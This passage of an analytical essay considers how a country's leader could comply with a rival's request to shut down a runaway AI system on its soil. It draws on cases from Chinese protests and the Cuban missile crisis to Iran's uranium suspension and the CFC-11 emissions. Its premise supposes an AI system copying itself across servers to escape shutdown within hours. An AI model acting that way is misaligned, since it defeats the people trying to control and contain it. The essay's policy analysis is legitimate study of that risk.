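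A technically pointless shutdown can also make the danger less believable. A is asking B to act because one particular system is dangerous. If A also switches off a system that works normally, people may conclude that both shutdowns are about diplomacy and that the danger in B is not real. A could avoid some of this confusion by saying openly that its own system is safe and that it is sharing the loss, but its voters might then reasonably ask why they should lose services because of another country's accident.

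### Reciprocity when there are only hours

Agreeing on an equivalent sacrifice takes time. A's government may need a legal order against a private company, and B may want to check that the servers are off. The AI system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Suppose the system has a 5% chance each hour of spreading so widely that a shutdown no longer helps. If A sends a bare request, there is a 40% chance that B complies at once. If A offers a matching shutdown, the chance rises to 60%, but the arrangements take six hours. The chance that a shutdown would still help by then is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the overall chance of success is 0.60 × 0.74, or about 44%, only slightly better than with the bare request. If the arrangements take eight hours, the overall chance falls just below 40%, and A would have done better to send the bare request.

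Much of the delay is avoidable. A controls its own servers and can begin switching them off before B answers. This risks some criticism at home if B then refuses, but in the tariff experiment 60% of Americans still approved of their country when China did not respond to its concession. The two governments could also agree on an hour to cut the power together, or B could go first while A publicly promised to follow by the next morning. The last option is the fastest, but it puts the political risk on B's leader, who will have made an unmatched concession and will also look naive if A breaks its promise.

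A could immediately promise to accept a similar request from B in future, but B's citizens would have no assurance beyond the promise itself, and those who remember A's sanctions may not believe it. They would have better reason to believe it if both countries had already agreed which data centres each would suspend, for how long, and who would check. Engineers could then act within minutes, and the two leaders would not have to bargain while the system was still running over whose sacrifice was larger.

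## Protests, censorship and polls: how nationalist opinion constrains leaders

In 1987 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, warned Japanese officials that young Chinese had strong feelings about Japan, and that further disputes would be impossible to explain to the people. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss quotes this warning in her testimony to an American congressional commission, *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (2013), and compares Chinese leaders who point to popular anger with American presidents who say that Congress has tied their hands. But Deng could evidently control his people when he chose to, since he ordered the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989.

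If country A asked country B to shut down AI systems, B's leader could reply that the public would never forgive it. A would then have to judge whether public anger really constrained the leader or whether the leader was using it to bargain.

### Protests that China allowed and protests it prevented

China's government has treated similar grievances very differently. It tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996, according to NCUSCR (2014), an American organisation that promotes relations with China. The government has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue that matters most to Chinese nationalists.

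*Powerful Patriots* (Weiss 2008) explains this pattern as a series of calculated risks. Protests against a foreign state can turn against the government, and they become harder to stop as they spread. By letting them begin, the government shows that it is serious and makes conceding more dangerous for itself. The foreign state may then concede instead, if it prefers the current leader to a likely successor. A government should therefore be more willing to allow protests when the stakes are high, when it expects the other side to back down, and when it is confident of keeping control.

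Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. On 8 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake. China's leaders met that morning and decided to guide the protests rather than suppress them, and tens of thousands of students marched that afternoon. Protesters set fire to the American consul general's residence in Chengdu, and embassy staff in Beijing destroyed sensitive documents in case the crowd broke in. The Chinese media did not report the American apologies until 11 May, when officials were already winding down the protests.

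On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. This time universities kept students off the streets, and police quickly led away the few demonstrators who reached the American embassy. The *People's Daily* ran a single story on its fourth page.

According to Weiss, the Chinese government expected President Bill Clinton to apologise in 1999 but feared in 2001 that the new president, George W. Bush, would escalate. The risk of losing control of the protests was greater in 1999, just before the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. Officials reduced that risk by supplying student leaders, slogans and buses, but this made the protests less convincing. American politicians soon accused the government of staging them, and the United States refused to go beyond an apology and compensation.

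The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Weiss acknowledges. The two crises differed in several ways, and she had to infer what Chinese leaders believed from interviews, memoirs and public statements. Chinese foreign policy experts were also more likely to think the bombing was deliberate than to think the collision was, which could explain why the government treated the two crises differently. But muted coverage in 2001 may have led people to think the collision was an accident.

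On either explanation, the government could hold back public anger when it wanted a settlement. In an interview with The Diplomat (*Jessica Chen Weiss*, 2014), Weiss describes the 2001 ban as a way to reassure the Bush administration while the two sides negotiated. One nationalist activist had told her that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose". But she also says that preventing protests often greatly damages the government's patriotic reputation.

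A could learn something about B's position from whether and how people protest at A's embassy in B. If police keep protesters away, B's leader may still be looking for a way to comply. If students arrive by the busload with printed banners, the leader is probably using public anger to bargain. The most worrying sign would be a crowd that the police had tried and failed to stop.

### One letter, two stories

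After the 2001 collision, the damaged American plane landed on Hainan with 24 people aboard. The United States demanded their return, while China demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and apologise. Like B's leader, China's government had to decide whether to do what a rival wanted while its own public was watching.

The solution was a letter that each government could describe differently. In *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for entering Chinese airspace, but that the full picture was still unclear. The crew left China the next day.

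Chinese officials had wanted the word *daoqian*, a formal apology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*, the American embassy's translation used *feichang baoqian*, or "very sorry", while Chinese state media chose *shenbiao qianyi*, an expression of profound apology. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 April, 2001* (2001) quotes the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, as saying that there was nothing to apologise for, and the *People's Daily* as telling its readers that China's firm struggle had forced the United States to say sorry.

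Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* credits the compromise partly to the language barrier and partly to the Chinese government's control of the press. B's leader would have less protection today. Anyone in B who can reach A's statement can translate it in seconds, and Koo and Quek's experiments suggest that a rival's claim of victory can undo a leader's efforts to present a concession as a success. Negotiators also spent six days on the letter, far longer than A and B would have with a runaway AI system. If A and B want an ambiguous statement, they need to draft it before any emergency.

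China released the American crew after eleven days but kept the plane until July, then returned it in five pieces aboard a Russian cargo aircraft. B's leader could likewise cut the power immediately but refuse to let A's inspectors into the building. This would show nationalists that B had not simply obeyed, and A would still get the shutdown it most urgently needed.

### When anger turns on the government

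In September 2012 Japan's government bought three disputed islands in the East China Sea from their private owner. Weiss, in *Nationalism and Anti-Japan Demonstrations in China* (2012), describes reports of protests in as many as 120 Chinese cities, where some crowds destroyed Japanese-branded cars and shops. Wallace and Weiss later counted 377 protests in 208 of 287 cities in *The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China* (2015). They argue that both citizens' readiness to mobilise and local officials' fear of unrest help explain where protests took place. If so, the protests were neither purely spontaneous nor simply staged on the central government's orders.

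*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) compared surveys from before and after the dispute began and found that hostility towards foreigners rose moderately, while general political support did not change. A leader who encourages anger at A may therefore risk unrest without gaining lasting support.

Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, when she was speaker of the US House of Representatives, is a clearer example of anger turning on the Chinese government. Yuan (2022), in *Perils of preaching nationalism play out on social media*, reports that most Chinese people paid little attention until the day before she arrived, when a series of official and semi-official statements led many to expect military action. The army command responsible for Taiwan said it would "bury all invading enemies" in a post that more than a million people liked.

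When Pelosi's plane landed safely, some nationalists felt that the government had lied to them. One wrote, "Don't put on a show of power if you don't have the power." A few Communist Party members said they wanted to resign out of shame. This looks very much like an audience cost. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* found experimentally that Chinese citizens approve of vague threats even when no action follows, but here vague official warnings had helped convince people that the government would act.

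The government soon regained control of the discussion. Censors rushed to delete posts that called its response too weak, according to Axios' *Nationalism rules China's internet during Taiwan tensions* (2022). DFRLab's *How Chinese social media reacted to Nancy Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022) analysed more than 66,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and found that state media's version of events dominated. When more American lawmakers arrived eleven days later, the main hashtag about them dropped off the trending list within 96 minutes.

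DFRLab also looked at April 2022, when Pelosi had planned an earlier visit. China's defence ministry threatened retaliation then too, but users were far more interested in the Shanghai lockdown. How strongly B's public reacts to a shutdown may also depend on what else is happening that week. DFRLab could count only the posts that censors had left online, so its figures show how quickly public discussion faded but not whether people were still angry in private.

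Xu (2024), in *China's Policy Response to Nancy Pelosi's Visit to Taiwan*, argues that the Chinese government weighed costs and benefits for itself and did not follow nationalist demands. Its restraint in not shooting at Pelosi's plane, which could have started a war, supports this. But China also held unprecedented military exercises around Taiwan, and nobody outside the leadership knows how much smaller they would have been without public attention. The episode at least shows that the government could disappoint its most vocal nationalists and remain firmly in power.

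### Do foreigners see resolve or a bluff?

Angry crowds help B's leader in negotiations only if A takes them seriously. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a 2022 survey by Andrew Chubb, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, of about 1,000 people in each of 11 Asian and Pacific countries. Respondents first read about a secret crisis in which China threatened their country with force and economic punishment, and estimated how likely China was to carry out each threat or to back down. They answered again after learning that China had made the crisis public through a threatening official statement, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests.

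Going public made 43% of respondents think China was more determined and 39% think it was less so. More respondents came to think China less willing to use force than more willing, but respondents generally became more convinced that it would impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. Vietnamese respondents tended to see online anger as a bluff but took street protests more seriously. Australians were the most sceptical that Chinese public opinion mattered.

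Chubb concludes that Chinese nationalism provokes more foreigners than it deters, but the margin was small. Nearly 20% of respondents became more supportive of sending military reinforcements, 17% became less supportive, and most did not change their minds. All respondents answered the same questions twice, and no group did so without reading new information, so some may have changed their answers anyway.

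Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 specialists in nine countries and found that they took Chinese public opinion much more seriously than ordinary citizens had. They became more convinced that China would use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. They also became more supportive of a military response and of standing firm.

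Crowds in B's capital might therefore persuade A's diplomats that B's leader needs better terms, but also make A's politicians less willing to offer them. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) found in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings* that people who disliked China tended to think it more determined, so those most convinced by the crowds may be the least willing to compromise. That could make it harder for A's president to offer a matching shutdown.

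### Ready to deal but not to back down

Surveys by the Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University give a broader picture of Chinese opinion than protests or social media posts. In *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations*, Zeller, Sexton and colleagues (2025) analysed a September 2024 survey of more than 2,200 Chinese internet users. Only 23.5% had a favourable view of the United States and its people, but 69.6% thought friendly relations were necessary for China's prosperity.

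People were much less flexible about territory. When asked about the disputed border with India, 79.7% preferred to maintain China's position even at the risk of conflict, and 20.3% preferred to negotiate and compromise. B's citizens might therefore accept a shutdown if they see it as technical cooperation but resist it if they see it as foreign control of B's territory. The first announcement could strongly influence how they see it.

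Poll wording also matters. In the same survey, 55.1% agreed that China should not use force against Taiwan under any circumstances. Yet when asked how long China should wait before using force, about 54% chose five years or less. Some respondents must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile, so one poll question about yielding to A would be weak evidence of what the public would accept.

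The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports the next published survey, which covered 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 57% expected the United States and China to reach a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs on both sides. Another 29% expected the United States to make great concessions, and only 5% expected China to do so. If the United States started another trade war, 62% wanted China to retaliate even if this damaged its own economy. The researchers describe the public as "ready to deal but not back down".

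This is encouraging for a joint or reciprocal request but discouraging for a demand backed by sanctions. If the United States kept restricting chip exports, 40% of respondents preferred to limit exports of rare earths, which are important industrial materials, and only 4% preferred direct negotiations. But the survey asked about trade, and people who expect a balanced agreement may not insist on one. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* notes that the survey avoided questions on domestic policy. It also did not ask whether people would turn against leaders who conceded, so it could not measure how much giving way would hurt those leaders at home.

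People may also be less willing to make sacrifices once they feel the effects. Yue ran two rounds of survey experiments with more than 3,000 Chinese citizens during the earlier trade war. People approved more of the government when it stood firm because this improved China's reputation for resolve, but they approved less if they expected economic losses. In August 2018, economic losses had at most about a fifth as much influence on approval as reputation did. By January 2019, after the trade war had escalated, losses had about half as much influence as reputation, and the two had roughly equal influence among people with a more positive view of the United States.

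B's leader has hours to respond rather than five months. At first, B's citizens would not have lost anything from A's sanctions, but they could already feel humiliated by its demand. Economic pressure is therefore likely to do least to make a concession acceptable when A most needs one.

### Russia's retreat from Kherson

On 30 September 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was annexing four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, and promised that their people would be Russian citizens forever. On 9 November his defence minister ordered Russian troops to leave the city of Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured since the full-scale invasion began. Putin left it to his generals to explain the decision on television.

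His approval rating did not fall. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, put it at 79% in October and November and 81% in December. It had dropped from 83% in August to 77% in September, when he began calling up reservists. Russians seem to have cared more about a call-up that could send their relatives to war than about losing a city Putin had just declared Russian.

Pro-war commentators were a more immediate problem. They had fiercely criticised the army after earlier retreats, and Sergei Markov, a commentator usually loyal to the Kremlin, called the withdrawal from Kherson Russia's greatest geopolitical defeat since the Soviet collapse. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, and Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, had been among the army's harshest critics, but both defended the withdrawal and praised the general who had recommended it. B's leader might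 similarly ask a respected hawk or general to publicly recommend a shutdown.

Kherson is only a partial parallel, because Russia yielded to Ukrainian military pressure rather than a request. The Russian government could also say it was saving soldiers' lives. B's leader could say something similar about hospital patients, but would have to explain why a foreign government noticed the danger first.

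Russians disapproved of empty threats in Smetana's experiment, but they may hide their opinion of Putin from pollsters. Timothy Frye and three colleagues tried to get around this with a list experiment, which lets people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it individually. As they describe in a 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, they showed half of their sample the names of three politicians and the other half the same names plus Putin's. Everyone said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones.

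In January 2015 the average answers were 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

When the researchers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. Chance could explain the difference between 81% and 86%, so most of his support appeared genuine.

The results from late 2020 and 2021 were much harder to interpret. Between 63% and 69% of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly, but the list experiments implied only 40% to 54%. The gap might mean that people had become afraid to criticise him. But the same method reduced apparent support for the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro from 56% to 34%, and few Russians had any reason to hide their opinion of him. People may undercount when a list is longer. The researchers therefore could not tell whether Putin's true support was close to the direct answers or below 50%.

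Each list estimate also had a margin of error of about 10 points. Even if the method worked perfectly, a similar survey could easily miss a 5-point fall in support after a shutdown.

Approval ratings are also a poor guide to what armed groups will do. In June 2023 Prigozhin led an armed mutiny against the military leadership and sent his fighters towards Moscow, while Levada's polls put Putin's approval at about 80%. The withdrawal from Kherson did not cause the mutiny, but the mutiny shows that a leader can be popular in the polls and still face a serious threat from a few thousand armed men.

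### Brazil refuses and Canada gives way

Elected leaders must worry more directly about public opinion. Two of them responded differently to President Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. On 9 July Trump threatened a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors accused of plotting a coup. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva refused, saying Brazil was a sovereign country with independent institutions. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September.

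Lula's approval in polls by the Brazilian firm Quaest rose from 40% at the start of June to 43% in mid-July and 46% in August. The margin of error for a change between two polls of 2,000 people is about 3 points, so the first increase could be due to chance, but the total rise of 6 points probably was not. Food prices were also easing, which may have helped him as much as his defiance did.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave way to Trump over a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on large American technology companies. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Carney's government announced that it would withdraw the tax. The White House press secretary said that Carney had "caved", which was especially awkward for him because he had won an election two months earlier by promising to stand up to Trump.

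Carney's support did not collapse, however, and about half of Canadians still approved of his government later that summer. Few voters had a personal reason to defend the tax, and Canadian business groups had wanted to abolish it. This fits the lesson of Suez, that giving up something unpopular may do a leader little harm. But Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods again on 1 August, so Carney's concession restarted the talks without preventing further pressure. Citizens who fear that one concession leads to another demand could reasonably cite this example.

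Nobody knows how popular Lula or Carney would have been after making the opposite choice, so we can't conclude that Lula gained 6 points by refusing or that Carney lost nothing by complying. Trump's requests also differed. He asked Lula to interfere with the courts, which Lula had no legal power to do, and asked Carney to drop an unpopular tax. Canadians may also have thought that Carney was giving up something minor to protect much more valuable trade. That is perhaps the most useful comparison for B's leader, who would be giving up some servers to prevent a disaster.

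### What could B keep secret?

Approval may stay steady after a concession because people accept it or because they never hear about it, and these are especially hard to tell apart in countries with censorship. In 1999 Chinese readers did not learn for three days that the United States had apologised, and a government could hide its own concession in the same way.

B's leader would have to hide both the outage and A's request. Whether people notice the outage depends on who uses the servers. If the AI system runs on a research cluster without outside customers, its engineers could switch it off without the public noticing, though some staff and the electricity supplier would know, and foreign intelligence agencies might. If the same building also processes card payments, stores hospital records or runs a popular chatbot, thousands of people would notice within minutes. In September 2025 a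 battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, disrupted more than 600 public services and became national news almost immediately.

A's request is easier to hide because people can't tell from an outage who asked for it. Fires, cooling failures and faulty updates can shut down data centres, so a technical explanation would be plausible at first. But investigators will look into a large outage, and customers seeking compensation will ask for evidence. If the leader invents a fire, engineers who know there was none could expose the lie.

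A safer announcement would be true but incomplete. B's regulator could say that it had found a dangerous fault in an AI system and had ordered a shutdown while experts examined it. If A's role became public a week later, critics could accuse the leader of leaving it out, but the stated reason would still be true. By then B's experts might also have their own evidence to publish. This approach works only if A's president does not claim credit for the shutdown.

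Complete secrecy could make the emergency worse. Other companies may be running copies of the same AI system, and hospitals may need to disconnect their networks. They can't act on a warning that B's government has disguised as routine maintenance. The leader has to disclose the danger, but can withhold the name of the country that raised the alarm.

Secrecy also gives an authoritarian leader the least protection from insiders, who may be the most dangerous group. Censors can keep A's request out of the newspapers, but security chiefs and generals would probably know about it, and some might have to carry out the shutdown. In Weeks's theory, these insiders are the people who can remove an autocrat. If B's leader fears them more than the public, showing them A's evidence before the shutdown may be more useful than hiding the request from everyone else.

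## Case histories: foreign demands to stop a dangerous activity

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy made a bargain with the Soviet Union but announced only half of it, keeping the rest from voters, Congress and several of his own advisers. A leader of B who wanted to comply quietly with a shutdown request would be trying to do something similar. Four later disputes, over Iranian uranium, Chinese factories, Russian hackers and global health rules, involved other ways to ask governments to act against a danger or to agree in advance how they would respond.

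### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union had secretly begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy revealed them on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade. This was a public demand from a rival, backed by the threat of force.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first replied in private. According to *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, an annotated record of Kennedy's crisis committee, he vaguely offered in a letter of 26 October to withdraw the missiles if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. In a second, public letter, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so Kennedy now had to answer a rival's public demand too.

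According to Chang and Kornbluh (1998), the United States agreed in 1959 to station fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, but by 1962 American officials considered them obsolete. Turkey still objected to losing them. In *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, a White House transcript, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze cites the American ambassador's view that a withdrawal was "absolutely anathema" there as a matter of prestige and politics. An AI system in B could likewise matter more to national pride than to the economy.

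On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and said the Jupiters would leave Turkey on their existing schedule. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this a hedged promise. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The public heard about the pledge but not about Turkey. When Dobrynin later brought a letter that put the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned it and said it could ruin his political career if it came out.

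Two of Kennedy's confidants, Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, helped to hide the trade. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes their magazine article, in which they accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of being the only adviser who had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy had just made such a trade. His approval rating rose from a little over 60% before the crisis to 74% in November.

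Secrecy protected Kennedy but hurt Khrushchev, who could not publicly claim credit for getting the American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. When his colleagues ousted him two years later, they complained about Cuba, but also about many other things, such as poor harvests and his erratic decisions. If two leaders trade concessions and only one concession is public, the leader who made it will suffer most of the political damage.

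Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, was in some ways more like B's leader than Khrushchev was, because the missiles were on his territory. Khrushchev agreed to remove them without consulting Castro. Castro then refused to let UN inspectors into the country, so American aircraft counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. If the runaway system belonged to a foreign company, a deal between A and that company's government could humiliate B's leader in the same way.

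### The plan that Kennedy never used

Kennedy had also prepared a way to give up the Jupiters in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* reports that his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed the plan 25 years later. On Kennedy's instructions, Rusk dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official. If Rusk gave the signal, Cordier would pass the statement to the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, who would propose that both sides withdraw their missiles. Kennedy could have accepted a UN proposal without appearing to obey Khrushchev.

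The request would have been multilateral and reciprocal, and the leader who had to comply would have written it himself. By Rusk's account, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew about the plan, so it might have avoided the suspicion that ruined the Russian diplomat Shuvalov after the Congress of Berlin. B's leader could likewise ask a trusted international official to call for the shutdown.

Khrushchev gave way before Kennedy needed the plan. Rusk said it was only one of several options, along with a tighter blockade, and that Kennedy would not necessarily have used it at once. The evidence rests heavily on Rusk's memory, since Cordier and Kennedy were dead by the time he spoke. His account is good evidence that Kennedy worried about how a concession would look, but not that the UN's involvement would have satisfied Americans.

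Thant did offer a more limited way out during the crisis. At American suggestion, he asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the blockade for a few days, and Khrushchev agreed. Thant also proposed to the Americans that the missiles be traded for a non-invasion pledge, and the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think the Soviet side may have suggested this to him.

Historians disagree about why Khrushchev withdrew. Dorn and Pauk (2009), in *Unsung Mediator*, write that newspapers in both countries praised Thant at the time, but that the public later came to believe Kennedy's threat of force alone had worked. The secret promise may not have been decisive either, because Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev was already inclined to settle for the non-invasion pledge when he learned of the promise. Bernstein finds that the American documents do not establish what Kennedy would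 have done if Khrushchev had held out.

### Iran's voluntary suspension

Enriching uranium can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for nuclear weapons. After an exile group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, pressed Iran for answers. Britain, France and Germany then negotiated a suspension of Iran's enrichment work.

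Iran first promised a suspension in October 2003, but the two sides disputed what it covered and Iran broke its terms intermittently. In November 2004 they reached a more detailed agreement in Paris. Its text, printed in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, recognises Iran's nuclear rights and calls the suspension "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". With this wording, Iran's leaders could suspend the work without conceding that foreigners had a right to stop it.

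The wording did not protect them from criticism. In a 2005 speech, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, recalled a loud public argument in 2003 over whether accepting tougher inspections was "a necessity or an act of treason". Ali Larijani, who replaced him in 2005, complained that Iran had given away a pearl and received a lollipop, according to the Stimson Center. Iran International's *Kayhan slams Rouhani over nuclear remarks, accuses him of past concessions* (2025) reports that the conservative newspaper *Kayhan* was still attacking Rouhani for the suspension twenty years later. But Iranians elected Rouhani president in 2013, so the suspension did not end his career.

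Iran may also have given up very little. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, quotes Rouhani as saying that Iran finished its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan during the talks, and that its stock of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, grew from about 150 to about 500. He said Iran suspended only activities in which it had no technical problems left to solve. Rouhani was defending himself against hardliners, so he had a reason to make the concession sound small. If his account is right, though, Iran's suspension is weak evidence that a leader can safely give up something valuable by calling the decision voluntary.

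### Did Iran refuse because the Security Council made it an order?

On 31 July 2006 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The resolution demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work and threatened sanctions if it had not done so by the end of August. The Council acted under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which provides for temporary measures. According to Kerr's *Iran Rejects Security Council Demand*, Iran replied on 22 August but did not agree to suspend the work.

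Iran ended its voluntary suspension before the resolution ordered it to suspend, so the order can't have caused that decision. Iran restarted conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005. It began removing IAEA seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, as the IAEA (2006) confirmed, and resumed enrichment there the following month, according to AP's *Iran resumes enrichment of uranium* (2006).

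The prospect of Council action may have mattered earlier. RFE/RL reported that Iranian officials had warned that any referral to the Council would end the voluntary suspension under a parliamentary bill. Iranian politicians had thus committed in advance to defying multilateral pressure, as B's leader might by making a hasty vow.

Calling the suspension "voluntary" also made it easier for Iran to start again. Iranian officials reminded the IAEA in 2005 that they had no legal duty to continue the suspension, and Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, thinks they were right on that point. A British negotiator then proposed using the Security Council to remove this argument, according to a leaked letter quoted in *Letter dated 31 July 2006 from the Permanent Representative*, by Iran's UN ambassador, Javad Zarif. The government's ability to end a suspension at will is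 a serious weakness when a nuclear programme runs for decades, but it matters less for an AI shutdown request if a few days are enough to contain the system.

Zarif also gave a historical reason for distrusting the Council. In 1951 Britain had asked it to treat the nationalisation of Iran's oil industry as a threat to peace, and two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the Iranian government. The fourteen votes for Resolution 1696 may have looked to Iranians like cover for these two old opponents. Even China and Russia voted for it, so a leader will not necessarily give way when the country's friends support a demand.

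Two other changes could explain the refusal. The first, the election of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, as president in June 2005, probably contributed but can't account for it alone. Iran had already threatened in May to break the suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion*, and the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had the main authority over such decisions. In Iran Watch's *Aghamohammadi* (2005), a security official says that top officials agreed on the restart in the presence of Khamenei and both the outgoing and incoming presidents, and that the decision was independent of the change of government. However, he had an obvious reason to present a united front, and the election may still have made Khamenei more willing to take the risk.

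The second explanation is that Iran's leaders became less afraid of an American attack. Rouhani said that they felt in danger after the United States defeated Iraq in 2003, and that they had decided to suspend some of the work even without a European deal. By 2006 American troops were struggling to control Iraq, and Larijani said an attack on Iran was unlikely because the United States would "run into problems". American officials still made threats, but Iranian leaders seem to have believed them less. This explanation fits the timing better than the change of president does. It suggests that Iran's leaders suspended the work out of fear, and that the voluntary wording mainly helped them explain the decision.

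By then the public supported defiance, but the government had helped to create that support. The Washington Institute cites an Iranian poll from January 2006 in which 85.4% wanted nuclear activities to continue, and describes rallies to which the authorities bused schoolchildren. A later survey, *Iranians Want Capacity to Enrich Uranium But Accept NPT Rules* (2007), found that most Iranians still wanted the capacity to enrich. A government that spends years calling a technology a national right makes that technology harder to suspend later.

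The Europeans offered one reciprocal step that required little of them. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) records Britain's offer to suspend further action in the Security Council if Iran suspended enrichment. Iran may have placed little value on this offer, because Britain would only have stopped applying pressure it had created.

### CFC-11 and the factories in eastern China

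The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. It banned production of one of them, CFC-11, from 2010. In May 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2013 and that some of the increase came from East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, according to its article *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*.

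A year later, foreign and Chinese readers learned that at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions came from eastern China. Researchers had traced it using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team wrote that their results strongly suggested a violation of the treaty. They obtained this evidence without entering China or hacking a factory. A could similarly try to trace attacks from B's data centre on computers outside B, which would give it evidence it could publish without revealing any spying.

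Chinese officials presented their response as enforcement of China's own rules. An environment ministry spokesman said that China "always earnestly fulfills its obligations" under environmental treaties (China Daily, *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*) and called it a responsible developing country (Cooling Post). The ministry acknowledged the foreign research. China Daily reported that officials had paid close attention to the 2018 study and launched a national enforcement campaign while they looked for the source. In September 2019, the environment minister admitted that China faced "new challenges" (Reuters, *China says faces 'new challenges' in ozone layer protection*, 2019).

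The officials were less ready to accept the scale of the problem. According to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said inspectors had checked 19 foam manufacturers and an industrial cluster and found one firm using CFC-11. They had also found two illegal producers. Inspectors later checked 1,172 companies. But China Daily put the CFC-11 seized between 2010 and mid-2018 at only 84 tonnes, about 1% of the extra emissions the scientists estimated for eastern China in a single year. A government can apparently act on a foreign warning without agreeing that it was accurate.

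Global emissions then fell by an estimated 26% in one year, from about 70,000 tonnes to 52,000, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). Science News reported that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 fewer than its average for 2014 to 2017.

The timing makes it uncertain how much the foreign evidence contributed. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so some of the fall may have preceded the first study. China had already been closing small polluting factories for other reasons. Park and colleagues say only that timely reporting and action by the Chinese government and industry "perhaps" prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Montzka and colleagues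 think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall, and rule out the COVID-19 pandemic because emissions had returned to earlier levels before it began.

This is the most encouraging of the five cases for a technical request made under an existing rule. It was also an easy case, because the factories were breaking Chinese law, nobody regarded them as national champions, and other foaming agents were available. B's leader could follow the Chinese approach most closely if the runaway system belonged to an obscure company that had broken B's own safety rules.

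### Russia and the REvil hackers

REvil was a Russian-speaking criminal group that locked companies' computers and demanded payment to release them. In 2021 it attacked the meat producer JBS, which paid $11 million, and the software company Kaseya, through which it reached up to 1,500 businesses. The case resembles that of a runaway AI system in that the Russian state was not openly responsible for the attacks but could act against the people on its territory who carried them out.

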